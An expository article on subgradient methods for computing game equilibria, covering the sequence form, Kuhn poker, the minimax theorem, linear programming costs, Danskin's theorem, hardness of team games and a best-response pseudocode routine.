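# Subgradient methods for computing game equilibria

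## Games, strategies and the function to be minimised

Subgradient methods for game equilibria are iterative algorithms that compute how to play a game against an opponent who replies as well as possible. The player chooses a strategy x, and the opponent, who may come to know x, chooses the reply that earns the most. If f(x) is the amount this reply earns, the player's task is to find the x that minimises f. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other side's loss, such an x is an equilibrium strategy. The function f is a maximum of linear functions, which makes it convex (bowl-shaped) but gives it kinks. Evaluating f at a point also yields a direction in which to move. With some changes, the same idea extends to games with a mediator, who sends the players private recommendations, and, with weaker guarantees, to games in which the players' interests are not directly opposed.

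### Strategies and best responses

In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, so x = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) means playing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. If a win is worth one point and a loss is worth minus one, then against x, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 0.1 and scissors loses 0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, the reply that earns the most against x. The function to be minimised, f(x), is the amount the best response earns, which here is 0.1. Against the uniform strategy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) every reply earns 0, so f is 0 there, and it is higher for every other strategy.

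The game is zero-sum, meaning the two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3.

The payoff matrix A has one row for each pure strategy of the player who chooses x and one column for each pure strategy of the opponent. If the opponent also mixes, with probabilities y, the expected payoff is xᵀAy, the sum of xᵢAᵢⱼyⱼ over all pairs (i, j). Here A always holds the opponent's payoffs, so the player choosing x tries to minimise xᵀAy. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign, so that this player maximises instead.

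### Three-card poker as a game tree

In most games, players move in turn and know only part of what has happened. The standard model is a game tree, in which each internal node belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is an action, and each leaf carries the payoffs. Information sets represent hidden information by grouping positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. A strategy must therefore prescribe the same behaviour at every position in an information set.

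Almost all of the theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets anything they once knew or did. Kroer (2022), in *Lecture Note 6*, puts this in a form that algorithms can use, where all nodes in a player's information set share the same last pair of that player's earlier information set and action.

Harold Kuhn devised a poker game small enough to analyse by hand. Miltersen and Sørensen's *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* uses an ace, a king and a queen. The example here uses a jack, a queen and a king, as does *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* by Bowling, Burch and colleagues. Each player antes 1 and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 then checks or bets 1.

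- If player 1 bets, player 2 calls by matching the bet, or folds.
- If player 1 checks, player 2 either checks as well or bets 1. After a bet, player 1 calls or folds.

A player who folds gives up the pot. If neither player folds, they show their cards and the higher card wins. The winner's profit is 2 after a called bet and 1 otherwise.

There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so the tree has 30 leaves. Player 1 has six information sets: one for each card at the first move, and one for each card after player 1 checks and player 2 bets. Player 2 also has six, one for each card after player 1 checks and one for each card after player 1 bets.

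### Why the obvious descriptions of a strategy fail

One could reduce the tree to a matrix game like rock-paper-scissors. A pure strategy is then a plan that specifies an action at every information set. With d information sets and k actions at each, there are kᵈ plans. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has 2⁶ = 64 plans. Some differ only in situations that the player's own earlier moves rule out. For example, a player who always bets the jack never has to decide whether to call with it after checking. Merging these plans leaves 27. Player 2 has 64. *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (Farina, 2023) sets up the resulting 27-by-64 matrix, which is easy to solve.

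The approach is already impractical for slightly larger games. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 information sets and, according to Bowling and colleagues, more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies.

A more compact description, called a behavioural strategy, gives a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, this takes six numbers. However, the expected payoff now contains products of these numbers. Suppose player 1 checks the jack with probability a and, facing a bet, folds it with probability b. The probability of reaching the leaf where player 1 has checked and folded contains the product ab, and so does the expected payoff.

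Because of this product, f need not be convex when written in these variables. For example, a strategy with a = b = 1 always checks and then folds, while another has a = b = 0. A player who flips a fair coin to choose between them will check and be willing to fold half the time. Averaging their values instead gives a = b = ½, and the product is only ¼. Averaging two behavioural strategies therefore need not average their payoffs, and an algorithm that moves in small steps along straight lines could get stuck at a point that is only locally best.

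### The sequence form

We can fix this with a change of variables, storing a and the product ab instead of a and b. More generally, we keep one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, equal to the product of that player's probabilities along the sequence. Von Stengel (1996) proposed this description in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* and called it the "sequence form". The Russian mathematician Romanovskii had found the idea independently in 1962.

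Farina works it out for player 1 in Kuhn poker. The first-move information sets for the jack, queen and king are A, B and C, and the corresponding sets after a check and a bet are D, E and F. Each set has two actions, so there are 12 sequences, which the vector x lists as x₀ to x₁₁. The table shows an arbitrary strategy in both descriptions.

| Information set | Behavioural probabilities | Sequence-form entries |
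|---|---|---|
| A: jack, first move | check 0.1, bet 0.9 | x₀ = 0.1, x₁ = 0.9 |
| B: queen, first move | check 0.5, bet 0.5 | x₂ = 0.5, x₃ = 0.5 |
| C: king, first move | check 0.75, bet 0.25 | x₄ = 0.75, x₅ = 0.25 |
| D: jack, after check and bet | fold 0.8, call 0.2 | x₆ = 0.08, x₇ = 0.02 |
| E: queen, after check and bet | fold 0.4, call 0.6 | x₈ = 0.2, x₉ = 0.3 |
| F: king, after check and bet | fold 0.1, call 0.9 | x₁₀ = 0.075, x₁₁ = 0.675 |

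Suppose player 2 bets with probability 0.4 after a check. For one particular deal, the probability of the leaf where player 1 checks and then folds the jack is 1/6 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8 in behavioural terms. In the sequence form it is 1/6 × 0.08 × 0.4, where 0.08 is the single variable x₆. Only one of player 1's variables now appears, so the expected payoff is linear in x. It is likewise linear in y, and is again xᵀAy.

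Not every vector of 12 numbers is a strategy. The entries must be non-negative, and probability must flow consistently down the tree:

- x₀ + x₁ = 1, x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₄ + x₅ = 1
- x₆ + x₇ = x₀, x₈ + x₉ = x₂, x₁₀ + x₁₁ = x₄

The equation for D, x₆ + x₇ = x₀, just means that after checking a jack and facing a bet, player 1 either folds or calls. In matrix form the conditions are

Fx = f₀, x ≥ 0,

where F has one row per information set and entries 0, 1 and −1, and f₀ = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). (The vector f₀ has nothing to do with the function f. Some authors also add an entry for the empty sequence, always equal to 1.) These conditions cut out a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. Any point between two strategies in it is again a strategy, and it gives the same distribution over outcomes as tossing a suitably weighted coin between the two before play begins. That was exactly the property missing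 above.

Division recovers the probability of folding at D, which is x₆/x₀ = 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. If x₀ is 0, player 1 never reaches D and may plan anything there. Von Stengel points out in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* that this division depends on perfect recall. The same sequence of the player's own moves must lead to every node in an information set, because otherwise there is no single number to divide by.

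The vector has one entry per action at each information set, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the tree, while the number of pure strategies grows exponentially. Leduc hold'em has 288 information sets with at most three actions at each, so the vectors of both players together have fewer than 900 entries. The representation is still used beyond zero-sum games. *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (2026) adopts it as the compact alternative to listing pure strategies.

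The payoff matrix shrinks as well. Each leaf corresponds to the cell indexed by each player's last sequence on the way there, and the entry is the payoff to player 2 times the probability of the deal. When player 1 has the jack and player 2 the queen, a check followed by a bet and a fold contributes 1 × 1/6, and a check followed by a bet and a call contributes 2 × 1/6. In Kuhn poker, 30 of the 144 cells are non-zero, one for each leaf.

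### The minimax theorem

With X and Y for the two players' polytopes, the function to be minimised is

f(x) = max over y in Y of xᵀAy.

In Kuhn poker, if player 1 chooses uniformly at random at every information set, f(x) = 5/12, so an opponent who replies perfectly wins an average of 5/12 of an ante per hand. If player 1 instead always checks, then responds to a bet by folding the jack, calling with the king, and calling with the queen one time in three, a perfect reply wins only 1/18 of an ante per hand.

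No strategy can push f below 1/18, because player 2 can secure that much whatever player 1 does. To do so, player 2 can bet or call with the king whenever possible, bluff with the jack after a third of player 1's checks and fold it to any bet, and check the queen after a check and call a third of bets with it. The upper and lower bounds are therefore both 1/18, which is the value of the game. Under best play by both sides, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 per hand because it has to act first.

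This agreement is no accident of Kuhn poker. Moving second, with knowledge of the other's strategy, can never hurt, so min over x of max over y is at least as large as max over y of min over x. The minimax theorem makes the two equal, and Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*, state it for sequence-form polytopes:

min over x in X of max over y in Y of xᵀAy = max over y in Y of min over x in X of xᵀAy.

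A problem of this kind is a saddle-point problem. If x solves the left-hand side and y solves the right-hand side, then player 2 cannot earn more than the common value against x, and player 1 cannot hold player 2 below it against y. Neither player gains by deviating, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Each player can therefore solve their own minimisation without knowing which equilibrium the other has in mind, which is not generally possible outside two-player zero-sum games.

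A strategy that minimises f protects against the strongest opponent, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate this with the game Guess-the-Ace. Player I may end the game at no cost, or offer player II $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. A standard equilibrium solver returned a strategy in which player II always guesses that it is, which is wrong 51 times in 52. Player I's best response is still not to make the offer, so this strategy has the same f as always guessing that the card is not the ace of spades. Miltersen and Sørensen fix this by slightly perturbing the game so that players reach every information set with positive probability.

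### Linear programming, and what it costs

There is a classical way of minimising f exactly. A linear program asks for the minimum or maximum of a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and reliable software for it has existed for decades. The problem of minimising f does not have this form at first, because it has a maximum nested inside a minimum. But for a fixed x the inner problem is itself a linear program: maximise (Aᵀx)·y subject to Gy = g₀ and y ≥ 0, where G and g₀ play the same role for player 2 as F and f₀ do for player 1. Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value. Replace the inner maximum by its dual, which is a minimum, and the two minima merge:

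minimise g₀ᵀv over x and v, subject to Gᵀv ≥ Aᵀx, Fx = f₀, x ≥ 0.

The new vector v has one entry for each information set of player 2. At the optimum, each entry is the amount player 2 can still collect from that information set onwards, weighted by the chance of reaching it. For Kuhn poker, the whole program has 18 unknowns. Repeating the same steps from player 2's side gives the dual of this program. The two optimal values are equal, which proves the minimax theorem.

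For a time, people solved poker games with linear programming. According to Waugh and Bagnell (2014), in *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation*, the first agents in the Annual Computer Poker Competition relied on off-the-shelf packages for this. The largest success was Rhode Island hold'em, a synthetic game with about a billion nodes, which Gilpin and Sandholm solved after merging strategically equivalent situations.

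Memory then became the obstacle. A general-purpose solver must store the whole matrix A, which can have as many non-zero entries as the tree has leaves. In poker, nearly every hand of one player can meet nearly every hand of the other, so the number of leaves grows much faster than the number of sequences. A method that only multiplies A by vectors can compute the payoffs from the rules as it goes and store little more than the strategies. Bowling and colleagues describe such a method's memory as growing linearly with the number of information sets, and a general-purpose solver's as growing quadratically. Their target, two-player limit Texas hold'em, has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets after symmetries are removed, which made quadratic growth infeasible. They estimated that even counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a linear-memory method that keeps a separate regret calculation at each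 information set, would need 262 terabytes without compression.

Time per iteration is the other problem. The simplex method and interior-point methods, the two main families of solver, work through systems of linear equations at each iteration by factorising large matrices into triangular ones, which often have many more non-zero entries than the originals. In *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (2017), Kroer and colleagues note that in large games these iterations take too long even when the program fits into memory and only modest accuracy is required. Researchers have therefore turned to first-order methods, which use only function values and slopes. These methods don't factorise matrices, so each iteration is much faster, but they need many more iterations.

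The case against linear programming is weaker than it looked ten years ago. In *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) observed that a payoff matrix with many entries may still have a simple structure. In poker endgames it splits into blocks that are essentially triangular. A triangular block with n rows, built from a single pair of vectors, has about n²/2 entries but can be rewritten as a product of two matrices with only on the order of n log n. Replacing A with such products shrank it by several orders of magnitude in some cases, and ordinary solvers became competitive with the best CFR variants on those endgames while still giving exact solutions. Linear and integer programming also remain the natural tools when a strategy has to meet extra conditions, such as a cap on how many actions it mixes between, an application that *Fast Payoff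 Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) singles out. A linear program may therefore be the better option when the matrix compresses well and precision matters, but it can't be used when the game is too large to write down.

### The subgradient loop

The simplest first-order method works on f directly. Waugh and Bagnell write the equilibrium problem as minimising a convex function with kinks, and show that a best-response calculation gives the slope information that a minimisation method needs. The method starts from any strategy x in the polytope and repeats four steps.

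1. Find a best response y* to the current strategy x, by a single pass through the game tree.
2. Read off the vector g = Ay*, which is a subgradient of f at x, the counterpart of a gradient for functions with kinks.
3. Move a short distance against it, from x to x − ηg, where the step size η is a small positive number.
4. Replace the result, which will usually violate Fx = f₀ or x ≥ 0, by its projection, the closest point of the strategy polytope.

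## The maximum of linear functions: convexity and subgradients

The first two steps of this loop rely on f being convex and on the vector Ay* being a subgradient of f. Both facts have short proofs that use only one property of the game, that the payoff xᵀAy is linear in x for each fixed reply y.

### Why f is convex

A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at those points. Take two strategies x and z, and a weight t between 0 and 1. For every reply y,

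(tx + (1 − t)z)ᵀAy = t xᵀAy + (1 − t) zᵀAy ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(z),

because no reply earns more than f(x) against x, or more than f(z) against z. The best reply to the averaged strategy is one of these y, so f(tx + (1 − t)z) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(z).

To interpret the inequality in the game, suppose the player tosses a weighted coin to choose between x and z. An opponent who sees the result can answer each strategy separately and earns the right-hand side on average, while an opponent who doesn't see it must use one reply for both and earns the left-hand side, which can't be more. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" and "always paper" each lose a full point to the best reply, but a fair coin toss between them loses only half a point on average.

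### Finitely many pieces

For a fixed x, the payoff is also linear in y. Every point of the reply polytope Y is a weighted average of its vertices (its corners), so the payoff at that point is the same weighted average of the payoffs at the vertices. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some vertex always earns the maximum. If y¹, …, yᵐ are the vertices, then

f(x) = max(x·Ay¹, …, x·Ayᵐ).

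The graph of f therefore consists of finitely many flat pieces that meet at creases. In a matrix game the vertices are the opponent's pure strategies. In the sequence form each vertex is a vector of zeros and ones that represents a pure strategy, and pure strategies that always lead to the same play share a vertex. The opponent may reply with a mixed strategy, but it never earns more than the best pure strategy.

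In Kuhn poker, player 2 has 64 such vertices, so f has at most 64 pieces. The number of vertices grows exponentially with the number of information sets. With a deck of 52 different ranks instead of three, player 2 would have 104 information sets with two actions each, and f would be a maximum of 2¹⁰⁴ linear functions, or about 2 × 10³¹, which is more than any computer could list. Yet the vector y would have only 208 entries, and a single pass through the tree would find the best piece at any x. The next section describes this pass.

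### A best response gives a subgradient

At a crease, f has no gradient, so the method uses a weaker notion. A subgradient of f at x is a vector g such that

f(z) ≥ f(x) + g·(z − x) for every z.

The right-hand side is a linear function of z that touches the graph of f at x and never rises above it.

Now let y* be a best response to x. If the player switches to some other strategy z, the opponent can still reply with y*, although a different reply may now be better. Hence

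f(z) ≥ zᵀAy* = xᵀAy* + (z − x)ᵀAy* = f(x) + (Ay*)·(z − x),

which is the definition above with g = Ay*. The calculation that evaluates f thus provides the subgradient almost for free. Boyd, in lecture slides for a Stanford course, gives this as a rule of thumb for convex functions in general: anyone who can compute f(x) can usually compute a subgradient too.

In a matrix game, each entry of Ay* is the amount that y* earns against one of the player's pure strategies. A step in the direction −g therefore moves probability away from the pure strategies against which y* earns the most. The subgradient inequality also limits where the minimum can lie. If f(z) < f(x), then g·(z − x) < 0, so every strategy better than x lies on the same side of the plane through x perpendicular to g, and the step goes towards that side.

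### A two-by-two example

Let the player choose between U and D, and the opponent between L and R, with these payoffs to the opponent:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | −1 |
| D | −1 | 1 |

If the player chooses U with probability p, then L earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and R earns −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. So

f(p) = max(3p − 1, 1 − 2p).

The graph is a lopsided V. For p below 0.4, R is the best response and f falls with slope −2. Above 0.4, L is the best response and f rises with slope 3. The minimum is at p = 0.4, where f is 0.2.

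Each slope comes from the table column for the corresponding best response, which is (2, −1) for L and (−1, 1) for R. Raising p increases the probability of U and decreases that of D by the same amount, so the slope is the first entry minus the second, or 3 for L and −2 for R.

At p = 0.4 the two replies tie. A line through the bottom of the V stays below the graph if its slope is anywhere from −2 to 3, and each of these slopes is a subgradient. One of them is zero, which confirms that the point is a minimum, since a horizontal line that touches f there never rises above it. To get zero from the two slopes, we need weights of 0.4 and 0.6:

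0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.

These weights are also a strategy for the opponent. Playing L 40% of the time and R 60% earns 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 against U, and −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 against D. The opponent can therefore secure 0.2 whatever p is, and p = 0.4 prevents the opponent from earning more, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. (The number 0.4 appears on both sides only because this payoff table is symmetric.)

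### Ties and Danskin's theorem

The same is true in any number of dimensions. If several replies tie at x, each gives a subgradient, and so does every weighted average of these subgradients. These are all the subgradients at x, so they form the convex hull of the vectors Ayⁱ over the active pieces, the linear functions that attain the maximum at x. The lecture slides *Subgradients* distinguish a weak rule, which finds one subgradient from any active piece, from a strong rule, which gives the whole hull. The weak rule is enough for the subgradient loop, but we need the strong rule to recognise a minimum.

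Ties are common at equilibria of tree games. In the earlier strategy that holds player 2 to 1/18 in Kuhn poker, player 1 always checks, then folds the jack to a bet, calls with the king, and calls with the queen one time in three. After a check, player 2 loses an average of 1 with the jack whether it checks or bluffs. Since player 1 never bets, player 2's choices at the three information sets that follow a bet don't affect its payoff either. Player 2 therefore has four free choices between two actions, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 64 pieces are active at this point.

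John Danskin's theorem describes how such a maximum changes in each direction. Danskin had military problems in mind, in which one side must build its defences "in concrete" long before a battle and the attacker knows exactly what they are. The payoff need not be linear in x. Danskin (1967), in *The directional derivative*, took x from ordinary Euclidean space and y from any compact space, of which a polytope is a simple example. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the rate of change of the maximum in a direction d is the largest of the rates for the tied replies. For f this means

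f′(x; d) = max of d·Ay over all best responses y to x.

When the best response y* is unique, f has an ordinary gradient at x, equal to Ay*. In the example, f increases in both directions from p = 0.4, at the rate max(3, −2) = 3 to the right and max(−3, 2) = 2 to the left.

When several replies tie for the maximum, the theorem does not guarantee that a step against Ay* lowers the maximum. The step lowers what y* earns, but it may raise what another tied reply earns. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a paper on training neural networks to withstand maliciously altered inputs, incorrectly states in a corollary that any nonzero gradient at a single worst-case reply gives a direction in which the maximum falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* refutes this with a counterexample.

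The same failure occurs in a small game. The player has three moves. Reply L earns 1, −1 and 0 against them, and reply R earns −1, 0 and 1. Both replies earn 0 against the uniform strategy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so f is 0 there.

- A step of 0.1 against L's subgradient, (1, −1, 0), leads to (0.233, 0.433, 0.333). L now earns −0.2, but R earns 0.1, so f has risen to 0.1.
- A step of 0.1 against R's subgradient, (−1, 0, 1), leads to (0.433, 0.333, 0.233). Here R earns −0.2 and L earns 0.1, so f has again risen to 0.1.

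The uniform strategy is still far from optimal. Moving probability from the third move to the second lowers both payoffs, and f reaches its minimum of −1/3 at (1/3, 2/3, 0). This direction is the negative of the average of the two subgradients, and an algorithm that computes only one best response at the tie would not find it.

Although the first of these two steps increases f, it still makes progress by reducing the distance to the minimiser from 0.471 to 0.419. Every point z with a lower value of f satisfies g·(z − x) < 0, so a short enough step against g brings x closer to that z. The name "subgradient descent" is therefore slightly misleading, and the convergence proof, which comes with the discussion of step sizes, tracks distance instead of f.

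### Optimality over a polytope

In the two-by-two example, zero was a subgradient at the minimum, but it need not be when the minimum lies on the boundary of the strategy polytope. If we change the payoff for U and R from −1 to 3, U is worse for the player than D against either reply, and f(p) = max(3p − 1, 1 + 2p) = 1 + 2p. The minimum is at p = 0, where the slope is 2. The function would keep decreasing for p < 0, but probabilities cannot be negative.

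The general condition takes this into account. A strategy x* minimises f over the polytope X exactly when f has a subgradient g at x* with

g·(z − x*) ≥ 0 for every z in X.

If f has a subgradient g at x* such that g·(z − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible point z, then x* is a minimiser, because the subgradient inequality gives f(z) ≥ f(x*) + g·(z − x*) ≥ f(x*).

For the converse, suppose x* is a minimiser. Then f cannot fall in the direction from x* to any z in X, so by Danskin's theorem, for each z at least one best response y satisfies (z − x*)ᵀAy ≥ 0. This y may depend on z, but von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a single mixture ȳ of best responses that satisfies the inequality for every z, so g = Aȳ is the required subgradient. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) states von Neumann's theorem for probability distributions and a payoff that is linear in each distribution.

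The condition expands to zᵀAȳ ≥ x*ᵀAȳ for every z in X, so x* is a best reply to ȳ. Since ȳ is also a best reply to x*, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The link between the weights at the kink and the opponent's equilibrium strategy therefore holds in general.

Kuhn poker shows why the mixture matters. Player 2's equilibrium strategy bluffs with the jack and calls with the queen one time in three each, so it mixes four of the 16 active pure strategies, with weights 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. A best-response calculation returns only one pure strategy, and it may well be one that always folds the queen to a bet, since player 1 never bets and the choice doesn't affect the payoff. Against that reply, player 1 would do better to bet the jack, losing ½ on average instead of 1. The subgradient therefore points away from a strategy that is already optimal. If player 1 started betting the jack and nothing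 else, player 2 would call with the queen and the king, and player 1 would lose 2 each time.

An algorithm that uses one best response at a time therefore has no automatic way to detect that it has reached the minimum. Even if it starts at the minimum of the two-by-two example, it computes a slope of 3 or −2 and steps away.

### Minimising a maximum and maximising one

All this applies when the player wants f to be small. Under the opposite sign convention, the player maximises a minimum. For example, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the zero-sum problem as maximising over x the minimum over y of xᵀUy. Setting U = −A makes the two problems equivalent, because the inner minimum is then −f(x), which is concave (dome-shaped), and the player ascends it instead of descending f.

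The wording in papers can obscure this. Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, compute a mediator's plan by minimising the largest gain any player could make by disobeying it. When they add a requirement on the players' total payoff, they describe "maximizing the new convex objective". This can only mean the inner maximisation, over deviations and a weight on the payoff requirement. The mediator still minimises the resulting function, and the algorithm takes descent steps on it.

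A different problem arises when the reply helps the player who chose x. Suppose two teammates share a payoff of 2 if they play U and L, 1 if they play D and R, and 0 otherwise. If the first plays U with probability p, the second can earn them 2p with L or 1 − p with R. The best reply is worth

f(p) = max(2p, 1 − p),

and this time the first player wants to make f as large as possible. The function is as convex as before, with its lowest point at p = 1/3, but the player now has to climb out of a bowl, and the two sides of the bowl differ in height. From p = 0.2, the best reply is R, the slope is −1, and a step uphill lowers p. The ascent ends at p = 0 with a value of 1. The best value is 2, at p = 1, and the method reaches it only from starting points above 1/3.

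At p = 0 the teammates play D and R. Neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Improvements by one player at a time will therefore never take them to U and L.

When maximising a convex function f, a subgradient step never decreases f. By the subgradient inequality, moving from x to z along a subgradient g raises f by at least g·(z − x), and this bound stays nonnegative when z is projected back onto the polytope. However, the ascent may stop at an inferior point. In minimisation, a single step may increase f, but the method can't get trapped at an inferior local minimum, because every local minimum of a convex function is global.

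### How hard convex maximisation is

In the teammates' problem, as in convex maximisation generally, some vertex of X is optimal, because the value of f at an average of vertices is at most the average of its values at those vertices. The player therefore doesn't need to randomise. *A Geometric Perspective on Polynomially Solvable Convex Maximization* (Han, Li and Li, 2026) describes the naive method of evaluating the function at every vertex. This works for a small payoff matrix but quickly becomes impractical, because even polytopes with very simple descriptions can have a huge number of vertices.

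If f has few linear pieces, it is better to maximise each piece over X with a linear program and keep the largest value. This works because the two maxima can be taken in either order. With m pieces, it takes m linear programs.

*Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) gives two examples that show how much the number of pieces matters. Both concern the size of a vector with d entries in a polytope described by a list of inequalities.

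- The max-norm, the largest absolute value of any entry, is a maximum of 2d linear functions: each entry and its negative. Linear programming maximises it in polynomial time.
- The 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values, is a maximum of 2ᵈ linear functions, one for each choice of signs in ±x₁ ± x₂ … ± x_d. Deciding whether it can reach a given threshold is NP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

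The second case resembles a game. The 1-norm of x equals the maximum of x·y over the cube Y of all vectors y whose entries lie between −1 and 1, so it has the form max over y in Y of xᵀAy, where A is the identity matrix. As in a large game, the polytope of replies has a short description and the best reply is easy to find, but the function has exponentially many linear pieces. Minimising such a function is a routine convex problem, while maximising it is NP-hard.

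Maximising a convex function can be hard even if the function is simple in other respects. Han and colleagues cite a proof by Pardalos and Vavasis that maximising a convex quadratic function over a polytope is NP-hard even when the function depends on only two linear combinations of the variables. They also cite a result of Mittal and Schulz that, unless P = NP, no general polynomial-time algorithm always gets within a constant factor of the maximum.

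### Teammates with private information

Strategy polytopes are a special kind of polytope, so these results don't by themselves show that team games are hard. Chu and Halpern, in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs*, settled that question with a game in which chance moves first and two teammates then move once each. They built it from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its three entries to hold, as in

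(z₁ or not z₂ or z₃) and (z₂ or z₄ or not z₁).

1. Chance picks a clause and one of its three entries, all with equal probability.
2. Player 1 sees only which variable the entry contains, and declares it true or false.
3. Player 2 sees only the clause, and names one of its three entries.
4. Both players receive 3 if player 2 has named the entry that chance picked and player 1's declaration makes it hold. Otherwise they receive 0.

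A pure strategy for player 1 assigns true or false to every variable. Player 2's best reply is to name, in each clause, an entry that this assignment makes true. Player 2 matches chance's pick one time in three and the prize is 3, so the expected payoff equals the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. In the example, setting z₁ and z₂ to true satisfies both clauses and earns 1, the maximum possible payoff. The players can earn 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and deciding satisfiability is the standard NP-complete problem.

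Given player 1's strategy, player 2's best reply is easy to compute. Both players have perfect recall, and their sequence-form vectors are short. The only difficulty is maximising the resulting f. Chu and Halpern add that essentially the same argument shows it is NP-hard to get within a certain fixed fraction of the optimum.

The hardness comes from the players' different information about the chance move. If there is no chance move, the players can find the leaf with the highest payoff and play towards it. If both observe the chance move, they can choose the best pair of actions for each outcome. But the problem remains NP-complete even if each player can narrow the outcome down to at most three possibilities.

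Many team games also have an adversary. In bridge, two defenders who cannot discuss their cards play against the declarer. Researchers often treat such a team as a single player with imperfect recall, who knows one defender's cards when making that defender's moves and forgets them when making the other's. How well the team can do then depends on whether its members randomise separately or together.

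Carminati and colleagues illustrate the difference with a signalling game. Chance picks a bit, and player 1 sees it and publicly announces a bit. Player 2, the teammate, and player 3, the adversary, then guess the original bit. The team wins if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong. If the teammates randomise separately, any information in the announcement helps player 3 as much as player 2, and the team can secure only one win in four. If they toss a coin together beforehand, they can agree that player 1 will tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. Player 2 then always guesses correctly, but player 3 learns nothing from the announcement, so the team wins half the time.

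When team members randomise separately, the team's problem is non-convex because it contains products of variables, as with behavioural strategies. Joint randomisation makes it convex, since the team then chooses a probability distribution over joint plans and minimises the adversary's best-reply value, which is a maximum of linear functions of that distribution.

However, the obstacle is now the polytope of joint strategies, which cannot always have a short description unless P = NP, as *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* (2021) points out. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) notes that even finding the team's best response to a fixed adversary is NP-hard. This is Chu and Halpern's problem again, since a fixed adversary is another source of chance.

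For a team against a single opponent, deciding whether the team can secure a given value is NP-complete, whether its members randomise jointly or separately. Carminati and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for higher complexity classes when two teams face each other. With joint randomisation the class is Δ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could get instant answers to NP questions. With separate randomisation it is Σ₂ᵖ, which contains Δ₂ᵖ and which most researchers believe is larger.

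These are worst cases, and some team games are much easier. *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* shows that a team with joint randomisation is equivalent to an ordinary player with perfect recall if all its members know the same things about what chance and the other side have done. More generally, Carminati and colleagues use a number k to measure how much the teammates' knowledge differs, and represent the team's strategies by a graph with at most |H|(b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹ edges, where |H| is the number of nodes in the game tree and b is the largest number of actions at any node. This bound is exponential only in k.

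Their experiments support this. On a three-player version of Leduc hold'em with 1.3 million nodes and k = 4, CFR on this graph reached an accuracy of 10⁻⁴ in 25 seconds, after 18 seconds of set-up. A three-player version of Kuhn poker with twelve ranks has only 33,001 nodes, but its k is 24, and the graph did not fit into 60 gigabytes of memory. An older method, which adds joint plans one at a time by solving integer programs, reached the same accuracy on the Kuhn game in under two seconds but had not finished on the Leduc game after six hours.

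## Finding the best response in one pass up the game tree

Suppose player 1 commits to a strategy x. Player 1's moves then become random events with known probabilities, like the deal of the cards, and only player 2 has decisions left. If nothing were hidden, player 2 could use backward induction, which Kroer describes as choosing the best action at a decision near the bottom of the tree, replacing the decision with the resulting payoff, and repeating until no decisions remain. With hidden information, however, player 2 must choose a single action for all the positions in an information set.

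### The algorithm

The procedure keeps a running total, value[s], for each sequence s of player 2's actions, including the empty sequence. All totals and all entries of g start at zero.

```
# 1. Weight the payoffs
for each leaf z:
    value[player 2's last sequence at z] += chance(z) · x(z) · payoff(z)

# 2. Choose actions, from the bottom up
for each information set I of player 2, later ones first:
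    best[I] = the action a with the largest value[I, a]
    value[sequence leading to I] += value[I, best[I]]
f(x) = value[empty sequence]

# 3. Write down the reply, from the top down
y*[empty sequence] = 1
for each information set I of player 2, earlier ones first:
    y*[I, best[I]] = y*[sequence leading to I]
    y*[I, a] = 0 for every other action a

# 4. Read off the subgradient
for each leaf z:
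    g[player 1's last sequence at z] += chance(z) · y*(z) · payoff(z)
```

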